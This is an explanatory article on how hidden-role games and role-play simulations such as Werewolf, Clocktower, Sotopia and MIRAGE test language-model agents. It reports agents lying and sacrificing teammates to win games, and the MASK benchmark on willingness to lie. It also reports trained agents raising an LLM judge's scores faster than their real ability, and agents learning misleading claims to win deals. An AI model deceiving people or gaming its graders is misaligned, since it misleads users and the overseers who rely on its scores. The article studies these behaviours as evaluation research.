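# Social simulations and hidden-role games as tests of language-model agents

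## What these test environments are and what they try to measure

Social simulations and hidden-role games are test environments in which researchers put several language-model agents together and record how they interact. An agent here is a language model that receives observations in turns and replies with speech or actions in pursuit of a goal. In a social simulation, the agents play people such as a buyer and a seller, the suspects in a murder mystery, or the residents of a city. In a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, each player has a secret role or team that the others try to infer, as in Werewolf or Avalon. Researchers use both to test how well a model persuades, cooperates, keeps a secret, lies, or catches a lie.

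A game of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf, illustrates what the records contain. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes a match in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the whole evil team and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the whole good team. The good team wins if it executes the Demon, the evil team's leader, before the Demon kills everyone. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role whose player learns who might be evil. One of the Demon's minions, whose power did not require him to be alive, whispered that he was expendable and suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the good players executed the minion. A good player whose role let him learn the dead man's identity then announced that he had been evil. Because the accusation was correct, the good team came to trust the Demon more than anyone else, and the Demon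 killed them one by one until evil won.

The match shows at least that copies of GPT-6 Astra can privately agree to sacrifice a teammate and keep to their story in public for the rest of a game. It doesn't show how often they manage this, since Patel ran 386 games and recounts the plays that struck him. It is also weak evidence about honesty, because the rules leave an evil team little chance of winning without misleading people. Human players often give up a teammate to gain trust, so Astra may have learned the trick from text about such games rather than worked it out itself. Claude Opus 5.5's play also helped the plan succeed. If the village had asked who stood to gain from a correct accusation, it might have executed the Demon the next day, and the plan would have failed.

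### Why fixed questions miss this

Most tests of language models are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They are easy to repeat but become less useful over time. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announces a public platform where models play games against each other, gives two reasons. A model trained on internet text may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, and once every model scores near 100%, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

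Questionnaires about social behaviour have a further problem, which is that nobody responds to the model's answers. FANToM, for example, tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, including when they are mistaken. It gives a model a conversation and asks multiple-choice questions about what the speakers know and believe. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) points out that such questionnaires yield reproducible scores but cannot test behaviour sustained over many turns. The paper reports results for ten models, none of them a current flagship, on its own collection of 22 games, which includes a good example of behaviour that questionnaires miss.

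In Chameleon, every player but one sees a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and those who know the word try to show this to each other without revealing it to the Chameleon. Then everyone discusses who the Chameleon is and votes. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue, but players named it during the discussion in 70% of GPT-5-mini's games and 96% of GPT-4o's, so a test of the clues alone would have missed these leaks. The players leaked the word when they justified their suspicions by explaining how the clues fitted it. After the clues *scrum*, *tackle*, *ruck* and *lineout*, for example, one player said that all four pointed to rugby. A Chameleon who is caught can still guess the word, and it guessed correctly in 63% of games after such a leak, compared with 15% when nobody had named the word. The prompt may partly explain the leaks, because it does not warn players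 that the Chameleon reads their discussion, although the rules list the Chameleon as a participant.

When other players can respond, a model's score depends on whom it plays. Some studies use self-play, in which one model controls every player. An even record could then mean that the model is excellent at both lying and detecting lies, or hopeless at both. He et al. exclude self-play from their tournament and use a round-robin, in which every model plays every other. The 2026 paper *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* treats social competence as a set of functions, including keeping track of roles, coordinating with partners and detecting deception, rather than a single property that isolated responses can capture.

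### What every environment contains

A haggling scene and a game of Werewolf have the same basic parts. A scenario or a set of rules fixes what can happen. Each agent has a role and a goal, and some of the information is public and some private. Both also need a turn order, some form of memory, a stopping rule and a score. One complete run, whether a conversation, a game or a simulation, is called an episode.

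The model interacts with the environment only through text. Software called the harness turns the state of the environment into prompts, reads the model's replies and enforces the rules. An early Werewolf study, *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), describes one such prompt. It begins with the rules, the agent's role, the abilities and objectives of every role, and some human advice on strategy. Next come the most recent messages, other messages that a heuristic has selected as informative, and the agent's own reflection on the game. The prompt ends with suggestions drawn from past games and an instruction to reason step by step. So when an agent fails on the third day to account for a claim made on the first, the model may be at fault, or the heuristic may have left the message out of the prompt.

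Private information takes several forms. In SocialGym, every message is public, visible to one team, or private to one agent. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark for studying lies, gives agents a scratchpad that the researchers can read but other agents cannot. A werewolf might write there that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, then tell the other players that Raj's hesitation looks suspicious. WOLF's harness also caps the length of debate and replaces malformed replies with a conservative default, so some recorded moves may come from the harness rather than the model.

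Agents need a rule for who speaks next, which people in a room settle among themselves. In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), they bid for the turn. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf tournament in which each speaker chooses to attack, defend or analyse. Defenders go first, so an accused player can answer before the case against them grows. The tournament's page gives two versions of the stopping rule. In one, the wolves win when they equal the villagers in number, and in the other only when they outnumber them, so a game at two against two would end under the first version and continue under the second.

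### The shape of a hidden-role game

Most of these games set an informed minority against an uninformed majority. The minority (werewolves, spies, the evil team) know one another from the start, while the majority know only their own roles but have more votes. Players alternate between open discussion, in which anyone can claim anything, and a group decision about whom to throw out or send on a mission. In Werewolf and Clocktower, a night phase follows in which the minority kills in secret, so the majority must vote out the killers before too many of its own players die. A few majority players usually receive private evidence. A seer, for example, may check one player's identity each night. Players who share such evidence help the majority vote, but they also reveal themselves as targets for the killers. Chameleon reverses this arrangement, with the majority sharing the secret and a lone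 outsider pretending to know it.

Both sides need theory of mind, the minority to lie well and the majority to catch them. The same agent can fail at it and then use it well within a few minutes. In one game of the round-robin Werewolf tournament, the model Kimi-K2 played a wolf named Hugo and remarked that the wolves had attacked Alice, who had survived the night. Nobody had announced the target, so only the wolves and the Witch, a villager with a healing potion, could know it, and Alice pointed this out. Hugo had lost track of what the others knew. He reasoned much better when he then claimed to be the Witch who had saved her, privately noting that the real Witch might stay silent rather than expose herself. The lie helped him until the real Witch used her killing potion to counter it.

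In ordinary Werewolf, the player who seems to be hiding something is usually the one to vote against, so the game tests detecting deception and deciding how to vote together. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) separates these skills by adding a Jester, who wins if the others vote him out, so an agent must also decide whose deception to act on.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

What an agent's win shows about its abilities depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability that its users say it measures. Studies in this field make claims about four different things.

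Skill at reaching a goal is the simplest to measure, since the agent either achieved what its role required or did not. But *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) notes that the final outcome alone may not reveal the quality of a decision. A villager can vote out a werewolf for a silly reason, and a well-reasoned vote fails if three others vote the other way.

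Willingness to deceive is harder to measure, because a hidden-role game requires some players to lie. The prompts in *WOLF* tell werewolves that they must conceal their identities and mislead others. This amounts to an instruction to deceive, although the description of *WOLF* says deception emerges from role incentives rather than arbitrary instructions. An agent that complies shows that it can lie on request. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a benchmark outside games, comes closer to measuring willingness. It first elicits what a model believes about a factual proposition, then pressures the model directly or indirectly to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief. This separates honesty from knowledge, since a model can know every answer and still be willing to deceive. Validation is limited even in research on the wording of lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyzes model-written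 statements in Chinese Werewolf, acknowledges that the earlier research behind its rating dimensions does not validate them as measures of deception by language models.

Some studies measure realism, meaning whether the agent does what a person in its place would do. *From Individual to Society* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey of simulations with language-model agents, uses the term algorithmic fidelity for a model's capacity to reproduce the responses of the people it imitates. An agent that imitates people faithfully may well play poorly, since people forget things, hesitate and lose.

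Others study the behaviour of a whole group, such as how an opinion spreads or how a small economy develops, which no single agent's transcript can show. Ding and colleagues observe that as simulations grow from one person to a society, the individuals in them become more varied and are modelled in less detail. A simulation could therefore get a population's average right even if its individual agents are unconvincing.

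An agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In SocialGym's Bargaining game, two agents divide tokens, and the one with the higher total wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half. Suppose, to simplify, that the split is 40 to 60 and that a refusal leaves both with nothing. If GPT-5-mini accepts, the pair collects 100 tokens, the most it can get, but GPT-5-mini loses by 20. GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers, giving up its own tokens to deny the other side a larger gain. Which of the two bargains better depends on whether the study measures wins or the pair's combined total.

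### From a simulated town to public rankings

Researchers used Werewolf to test artificial agents before language models could play it, and *Beyond What to Say* (2026) traces that work back to 2017. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with strategic reasoning and reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances. In 2023 Park and colleagues built Generative Agents, a sandbox community of language-model characters with short-term and long-term memory, created by prompting rather than training. Neither project was a benchmark for ranking models. The same year, *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* had models play Werewolf in free conversation without extra training, and the AIWolfDial contests of 2023 to 2025 added many more agent designs. *Werewolf Arena* ran a tournament between Gemini and GPT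 models in 2024. Google's public platform, Game Arena, opened with chess and later added Werewolf and poker. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all of the platform's rankings at the time.

### Where the scores come from

The studies rest their scores on six kinds of evidence.

- An LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and scores it against a written rubric, rates the role-played conversations of Sotopia.
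- A written solution supplies the right answer in the murder mysteries of MIRAGE, where the script settles who did it.
- An outcome score comes from the rules alone, as a win, a loss or a number of points.
- Statement-level measures label single utterances as deceptive or not, or record how far one accusation shifts a listener's beliefs, as *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) does.
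- Comparison with people sets the agents' play beside that of humans in the same game.
- Fit to social data sets the results of a simulated population, such as AgentSociety, beside what researchers know of real ones.

An LLM judge can rate things that no rule covers, such as whether a quarrel left a friendship intact, but it also brings biases. He and colleagues list favouring answers in a certain position, long answers, and answers from the judge's own model. Scores based on game outcomes avoid these biases, and researchers have begun to train models on them. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined training on examples with reinforcement learning on game results. This raised the win rate of the small model Qwen3-4B against the much stronger Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 81% on three games. On three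 games outside the training set, it rose from 39% to 54%. Some of the skill carried over, but the smaller gain suggests that much of a high win rate can come from familiarity with the particular game.

Tournaments usually report outcome scores as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A fitting procedure gives each model a number $R$ such that the gap between two models' numbers yields an expected win rate:

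$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. Patel puts GPT-6 Astra about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, so the exponent is −1.075 and Astra's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 0.084), or 92%, as he reports. Only rating gaps within one pool of players are meaningful, so a 1200 in one tournament can't be compared with a 1200 in another.

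A single rating can also hide a difference in how well a model plays each side. In Resistance, where spies sabotage the missions of a majority that cannot identify them, GPT-5-mini had the best majority-side rating of SocialGym's ten models, 1296, but a middling 1076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B was about as good a spy, at 1050, but had the lowest majority-side rating, 603. SocialGym therefore rates each side separately. It also runs games in which every player moves at random, to measure how far the game itself favours one side.

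## Role-played conversations scored by a judge: Sotopia

Most conversations have no rules that decide who won, so agents can't be scored on the outcome. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an environment for testing agents in ordinary conversations. Two agents play characters with private goals and talk for up to 20 turns, then an LLM judge scores each of them.

In one scenario, two friends are camping on a night that turns cold. William wants to keep the only blanket, and Mia wants to persuade him to share it. When she asks for it, he answers that he needs it more. She proposes sharing, and he says he isn't comfortable being so close. Mia puts on more clothes and moves away. According to the evaluation, she did not achieve her goal and the friendship seems worse. A rule could have recorded who ended up with the blanket, but not the damage to the friendship.

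### How an episode is built

A Sotopia task combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. The characters come from a pool of 40 that GPT-4 generated and the researchers corrected in places. Each profile gives an age, an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style, one fact that others know and one secret. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reprints the profile of one character, a software developer who secretly donates to charities.

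The relationship between the characters determines what each agent can read about the other. Family members, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see only the name, occupation, pronouns and public fact, and strangers see nothing. Neither agent sees the other's goal. In one scenario, both agents know that a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, but the seller doesn't know that the buyer's goal is to buy it for $80, and the buyer doesn't know that the seller's goal is to sell it for $90.

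GPT-4 also wrote the 90 scenarios. It based 60 of them on short descriptions of social situations from existing datasets and the other 30 on templates for haggling over second-hand goods or finding a mutual friend. The researchers edited the scenarios by hand and threw out 10%. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks in total.

At each turn an agent chooses to speak, communicate without words (with a smile or a hug, for example), take a physical action, do nothing or leave, and then writes out the details. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people normally finish most of the tasks within it. The harness adds each action to the transcript but doesn't simulate its effects. If an agent calls 911, no ambulance comes, and no ledger records whether the buyer paid for the chair. Even the financial score therefore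 depends on the judge's interpretation of the conversation.

Zhou and colleagues also selected a hard subset of 20 tasks, Sotopia-hard. For each task, they estimated the highest score any model might reach (the average plus three standard deviations) and the lowest GPT-4 might get (its average minus three standard deviations), then chose the tasks with the largest gap between the two. Later papers use the same name for a larger set of episodes. Wang, Yu and colleagues, for example, run 14 hard scenarios with ten pairs of characters each, for a total of 140 episodes. "Hard" scores from different papers may therefore cover different conversations.

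### The seven scores and their average

The scoring rubric, SOTOPIA-EVAL, has seven dimensions. The judge writes out its reasoning for each and then gives a whole number.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
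| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now or in the long term |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it revealed what it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social norms or laws |

Secrets and social rules have no positive scores because the researchers treat discretion and decent behaviour as the least one can expect. The overall score is the plain average of the seven. Suppose an agent gets 9 for believability, 2 for relationship, 3 for knowledge, 0 for secret, 0 for social rules, 1 for financial benefits and 7 for its goal:

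$$\frac{9+2+3+0+0+1+7}{7}=\frac{22}{7}\approx 3.14$$

If the agent had also leaked a critical secret, its secret score could have dropped to −10, lowering the average by 1.43 points to 12/7, or 1.71. If it had kept the secret and achieved its goal completely, the three extra goal points would have raised the average by only 0.43, to 25/7, or 3.57. An agent that leaked the secret to achieve its goal completely would average 15/7, or 2.14, which is lower than if it had kept the secret and scored 7 for its goal.

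The judge rarely gives such penalties. The four models in the original study averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 for secrets, which changes the overall score by at most 0.02. Believability contributes far more to the total, accounting for 9.28 of GPT-4's 23.17 points before averaging. But GPT-3.5 scored 9.15 on believability, so it barely distinguished the two models. The goal score is more informative than the average for most comparisons, and most later papers report it first.

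Papers also differ on the range of the financial score, and therefore on the range of the average. The original paper gives the financial range as −5 to 5 in its text, its results and the judge's prompt, and the SocialGym paper by He and colleagues repeats it. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) give 0 to 10 in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) puts the overall score between −25/7 and 45/7, which also requires a financial range of 0 to 10, since the original ranges allow −30/7 to 40/7.

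This may be an error in the write-up, because the 2025 paper refers readers to the original for its prompts. But if the judges did use the 0 to 10 scale, the averages are not comparable. When no money is at stake in a conversation, a judge using the original scale should give 0, while one using 0 to 10 might give the midpoint, 5. That alone would add 0.71 to the average, more than the 0.38 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original study.

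*ALSO* (2026), a paper on choosing strategies for social agents, rescales every dimension to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. Rescaled from the original ranges, the example above would score 0.74 instead of 3.14. This difference is less of a problem because every original range is ten points wide, so rescaling doesn't change any ranking of agents.

### How far the judge agrees with people

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and checked it against human raters on 222 episodes. Two people rated each episode, drawn from the 43 of 235 candidates who passed a qualifying test. The raters agreed only moderately, even after the researchers merged the 11-point scale into five bands, so the judge could not have matched them perfectly. The table shows the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human average, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no linear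 relation.

| Dimension | Models play the characters | People play the characters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | none given |

GPT-4 was a usable judge of whether an agent achieved its goal, but a poor judge of whether it behaved properly while pursuing it. It was also too lenient, giving the GPT-4 agent an average of −0.07 for social rules where human raters gave −0.36. Leniency probably also explains the empty cell in the table. On the hard tasks, the judge gave every human player a perfect 0 for secrets, and a correlation can't be calculated when all the scores are the same. Human raters gave an average of −0.50 for secrets when two people talked to each other.

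These dimensions matter most to anyone worried about manipulative agents, and better instructions did not improve the judge's scoring of them. When the researchers described each band of the scale in more detail, the correlation for social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59, and the one for secrets fell from 0.22 to 0.03. These figures are for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer judges may well do better, but a paper that uses one can't show that by citing the 2023 correlations.

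### What the first study found

The original results are dated, but they set the pattern for later work. Averaged over different partners, the judge's scores for goal completion were 7.62 for GPT-4, 6.45 for GPT-3.5, 5.38 for Llama-2-70b-chat and 4.10 for MPT-30b-chat. People rated a sample that excluded MPT, and gave GPT-4 7.30, GPT-3.5 5.19 and Llama-2 4.27. The order is the same, but the judge's scores were more than a point higher than people's for the two weaker models and only a third of a point higher for GPT-4. If the judge, also GPT-4, had simply favoured its own conversations, GPT-4's score would have been inflated the most.

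Strong models did worse when paired with weak ones. In a scenario where two people try to find a mutual friend, GPT-4 kept asking Llama-2 whether it knew certain people, Llama-2 kept failing to answer, and both missed the goal. Most Sotopia scenarios need some cooperation, so an agent's score depends partly on its partner.

People then played the 20 hard tasks without knowing who or what their partner was, in 20 conversations with each other and 40 with GPT-4. For goal completion, the judge gave people 5.95 when they talked to GPT-4 and 6.15 when they talked to each other, and gave GPT-4 4.85. Human raters gave 6.53, 6.05 and 5.25 respectively, and only the 6.53 was significantly higher than GPT-4's 5.25. The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because the researchers had selected the tasks on which it might fall furthest short.

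In the transcripts, GPT-4, playing a buyer with a target of $454, sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any further haggling pushed the price above its target. A person in the same role started at $400. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise, while people held out for what they wanted. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and the rubric doesn't directly reward brevity. It often restated what its partner had said before answering.

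### One writer or two agents

Sotopia prompts each agent separately and withholds the other's goal. Many simulations instead have one model write the whole conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested whether this matters. They compared an omniscient setting, in which a single model writes every speaker's lines with full knowledge, with settings in which each speaker has private information. The models did better at social tasks in the omniscient setting and struggled when information was unevenly spread, as it is between real people.

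The sale of the antique chair shows why. A model that writes both parts knows that the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90, so it can have the buyer offer $85 at once and the seller accept. The result reads like a skilful negotiation, but the model has skipped most of what negotiating involves. Separate agents have to ask, guess and bluff to find out what the other will accept.

A fluent simulated dialogue is therefore poor evidence that two agents could have produced it. Such dialogues are also risky as training data, since an agent could learn to make well-judged offers that depend on a figure it will not have when it acts alone. Self-play has much less of this problem because each copy of the model sees only its own prompt and cannot read the other's goal, though the copies may share habits that make it unusually easy for them to deal with each other.

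Each Sotopia episode also stands alone, so agents don't face the later consequences they would in real dealings. A buyer who lies about his budget, for example, never meets the seller again. Goel and Zhu's *Lifelong-Sotopia* (2025) chains episodes together. *SocialVeil* (2026) describes it as connecting events through memory to assess whether an agent behaves consistently over a long period. This tests memory as well as social skill, because an agent that contradicts a promise from three episodes earlier may have broken it knowingly or failed to recall it.

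### Training agents on the judge's scores

A judge's scores can also be used to train a model. Wang, Yu and colleagues built Sotopia-π to test this. They had GPT-4 invent new tasks that did not overlap with the test set and used 100 of them per round of training, each with ten pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated the resulting conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, to produce the replies in those with high goal scores.

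The researchers trained the model on two kinds of conversation. In behaviour cloning, it imitates conversations between two GPT-4 agents, and in self-reinforcement, it imitates the best 20% of its own conversations. The strongest agent was trained with behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement. Each agent talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 episodes from the hard scenarios, and both GPT-4 and human raters scored the agent's goal completion.

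| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The judge rated a model with 7 billion parameters almost as highly as GPT-4, but human raters scored it about a point below GPT-4. Training raised the best agent's score by 2.46 points in the judge's ratings and by 1.40 in the human ratings, a little over half as much.

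The most likely explanation is that the model learned to earn high scores from GPT-4 as well as to reach its goals, since GPT-4 both selected the training data and graded the result. It is less likely that GPT-4 was just favoring its own style, which the cloned agents had picked up, because GPT-4's own agent should then have had the largest gap. Its gap was less than half that of the best trained agent. The small model may have copied a successful negotiator's phrasing more closely than its negotiating skill.

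These results are imprecise because they come from only 28 episodes. In the human ratings, the best agent's improvement in goal completion over untrained Mistral fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and its deficit against GPT-4 fell well short (p = 0.213). The near-tie in the judge's ratings was partly luck, because on the larger set of 140 hard episodes the judge scored the agent 5.34 and GPT-4 5.92. The widening gap between the judge's and the human raters' scores is still the most useful result in the Sotopia literature, because it shows how a benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

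Training also improved scores on dimensions other than the goal. Human raters scored the best agent 2.05 points above untrained Mistral for believability and 1.91 for relationship, both significant differences. A separate test used a single task in which one character wants to injure someone and the other tries to prevent it. As the would-be attacker, untrained Mistral went ahead with the attack in every conversation where it stayed engaged, and the best agent did so in 44%. Each agent played each role in only nine conversations, so this is at most anecdotal evidence, though encouraging. In tasks like this, the rubric oddly gives an agent a higher goal score for doing harm, and only the other dimensions can count against it.

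### Giving credit to single utterances

Sotopia-π keeps or discards whole conversations. A clumsy remark in a successful negotiation becomes training data, and a clever offer to someone who refuses to budge goes to waste. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, tried to credit each utterance separately. A model such as GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives every utterance $a_t$ a share of the credit, $\mathcal{A}$, between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply this by the goal score $G$ for the whole episode $\tau$:

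$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$$

In an episode that scored 9, an offer that made the deal possible, with a share of 0.9, gets 8.1, and small talk with a share of 0.2 gets 1.8. In a conversation that failed with a score of 2, an equally good offer also gets 1.8. The method separates good remarks from bad ones within a conversation, but it can give a good offer to a stubborn partner the same credit as small talk with an easy one.

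Yu and colleagues repeat the procedure for other dimensions of the rubric, put the results on a common scale and take a weighted average. Relationship and knowledge help most, apparently because friendly or curious remarks keep a conversation going until a deal becomes possible. The researchers then train a reward model to predict these averages from the conversation so far, since the outcome is still unknown mid-conversation. Finally, they train the agent with reinforcement learning, sampling replies and making those that the reward model scores highly more likely.

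The trained agent scored 8.31 for goal completion on the full task set and 7.17 on the hard one. To support their method of assigning credit, the researchers report that different families of language model largely agree on which utterances helped, with rank correlations above 0.7. This shows that the labels are reproducible, but they could still be wrong, since the models could all be crediting the remark that sounds most persuasive. Testing whether an utterance made a difference would require replacing it and rerunning the rest of the conversation. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides the credit in a more principled way, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which contributors could have joined.

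Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can secure a better deal. An agent trained mainly on goal completion could learn to make such claims. The social-rules score is meant to penalize them, but it is one of the dimensions on which the original judge's scores agreed least with human ratings.

Wang, Chong and colleagues worry about a related failure, that agents learn shortcut phrases instead of social reasoning. They split each turn in two. The model first thinks about the situation and writes down a strategy, and then writes a reply with the strategy, but not the thinking, in its prompt. An LLM judge scores the goal before and after the reply. If the score was $s$ and changes by $g$, the reward is

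$$r^{\text{goal}}=\frac{\hat g+1}{2},\qquad \hat g=\begin{cases} g/(10-s) & \text{if } g\ge 0\\ g/s & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

A reply that raises the score from 6 to 8 gains half of the points still available, so $\hat g$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. A reply that raises it from 8 to 9 gets the same reward.

The researchers noticed that the judge could give different scores to nearly identical conversations, so a model trained on those differences would be learning from noise. They therefore sample several replies at each turn and measure the variance in their goal scores. The replies earn the goal reward if the variance exceeds a threshold, and otherwise earn a reward for following the strategy. A further factor lowers the reward for replies that repeat the agent's previous turn.

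A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained in this way scored 8.78 on the full set and 7.65 on the hard one, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. GPT-4o as the agent scored 8.19 and 6.97. The abstract gives the advantage on the full set as 7.32%, but the reported scores give 7.20%. The untrained model scored 6.71, so training greatly improved the judge's ratings. In Sotopia-π, the same model both trained and graded the agent. Here Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training rewards instead, although the two judges can still share the same weaknesses.

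The evidence that the agent learned human-like reasoning rather than shortcuts is much weaker. Three linguistics graduate students picked the best strategies and replies for 50 moments from hard conversations, and they preferred the full method. But they compared only three versions of the researchers' own training scheme, so no human rating supports the win over GPT-4o. When the researchers removed the reward for following the strategy, the goal score fell only from 7.63 to 7.50, which suggests that most of the score comes from simply pursuing the goal.

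### Scores from current judges

The 2026 comparison with GPT-4o also shows that the benchmark leaves strong models little room to score higher. Seven large models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored between 7.82 and 8.42 on the full set, and the models built for long reasoning did no better than the others. None of the seven is current. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, using recent judges but a small agent, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. Neither paper therefore shows how well today's flagship models do in Sotopia.

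Gong and colleagues wanted an agent that reaches its goals without wasting words. During training, a larger model proposes two alternatives to each of the agent's replies, one that says the same thing more briefly and one that may change the strategy. The partner answers each version once. The method then measures how much each exchange raises the probability that the agent's own model assigns to the text of its goal. It selects a revision by the gain per token, and the larger model uses that revision to guide the agent's training. The method doesn't use a judge's score, which removes the most direct way for the agent to learn to please a judge.

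With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, the trained agent scored 5.61 for goal completion on the full set, up from 4.33, and 4.37 on the hard set, up from 3.46. It used slightly fewer words than before training. An agent trained with another method scored lower on goal completion, at 5.28, but had a higher average across the seven dimensions (2.79 against 2.71) because it did better on relationships (1.49 against 0.82). Which agent is more socially intelligent depends on how one weighs goals against relationships.

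The researchers also ran the published Sotopia-RL agent. It scored 8.31 in its own paper but 4.79 here, with a different judge and an untrained Qwen3.5-4B as its partner. The agent was the same, so a Sotopia score means little without the names of the judge and the partner. The Sotopia-RL agent also used about 1,100 tokens per conversation, four times as many as the agent trained to use fewer tokens.

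To separate the judge's influence from the partner's, Gong and colleagues had three judges score the same transcripts. On the full set, the trained agent got 5.61 from DeepSeek-v4-pro, 5.25 from GLM-5.2 and 4.19 from Kimi K2.6. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by 1.42 points, which is more than the 1.28 points the agent gained from training in DeepSeek's ratings. But all three judges ranked the four agents in the same order.

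On the 70 hard episodes, the judges agreed only on first place. DeepSeek and Kimi ranked the untrained model last of the four, while GLM ranked it second, ahead of an agent that was only told to be concise and one trained by a simpler method. The researchers note that agreement among the judges does not show that they agree with people. Given how human ratings differed from the judge's scores for Sotopia-π, people need to rate a new training method's conversations before anyone can say how much of its gain is real.

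## Murder mysteries with a written solution: MIRAGE and Jubensha

Sotopia's scores change with the judge because no rule determines who handled a conversation well. A scripted murder mystery at least has a right answer, because its author decides in advance who killed the victim. Each player receives part of the story, and the players use these parts to try to identify the killer. In China the game is known as Jubensha ("scripted murder") and has been very popular since the late 2010s.

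*Deciphering Digital Detectives* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes six stages of play. Players choose characters, learn whether they are the murderer or a civilian, and read their characters' scripts. Then they receive clues, discuss the case for several rounds and vote anonymously. The civilians win if the murderer gets the most votes; otherwise, the murderer wins.

The discussion is difficult because even a player who didn't kill the victim may want to hide useful evidence. In one of their cases, Dr. Ling's script has her about to crawl through a ventilation duct at 23:00 to kill the victim, Boss Yang, when she hears a thump. She later finds him already dead. Secretary Wen's script has Wen in the same duct at 23:00, leaving Yang's room. Together the two scripts explain the thump, but Ling can't report it without explaining what she was doing at the duct.

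### How MIRAGE runs a case

*MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) turned eight such scripts into a benchmark. The name stands for Multiverse Interactive Role-play Ability General Evaluation, and some unrelated benchmarks are also called MIRAGE.

Each of the eight scripts has a different combination of three features. Players read the script all at once or in stages, the setting is realistic or not, and the ending is fixed or depends on what the characters do. The shortest script, about a cruise ship, has 3,039 words, and the longest, *Fox Hotel*, has 62,224. The scripts have two to ten characters and 14 to 82 clues. Cai and colleagues report that models do better on scripts with fixed endings, but there are only four scripts of each kind, and they also differ in plot, length and cast.

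Each character's script has six parts: a background story, what the character saw and did during the events, relationships, personality and manner of speaking, goals, and any special rules. Play has three phases.

1. In open conversation, each character speaks once per round.
2. In the interaction phase, a character either questions another, who has to answer, or investigates a place and reveals a clue. Clues are extracts from the characters' scripts, and everyone sees them.
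3. After five rounds of conversation and interaction, the players accuse suspects and vote.

Four modules support the agents. One summarizes the history when it no longer fits into the model's input, and another sends back replies that the harness can't parse. After every conversation phase, the other two record how much each agent trusts and suspects the others. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries can affect decisions. If solving a case depends on one time of day, a summary that omits it could make the case unsolvable.

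### The vote and the four indices

MIRAGE reports a score for the vote, called Victory, and four indices, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | Finding the culprit | Count of votes |
| Trust Inclination Index (TII) | How far the others trust a character | Ratings by the playing models |
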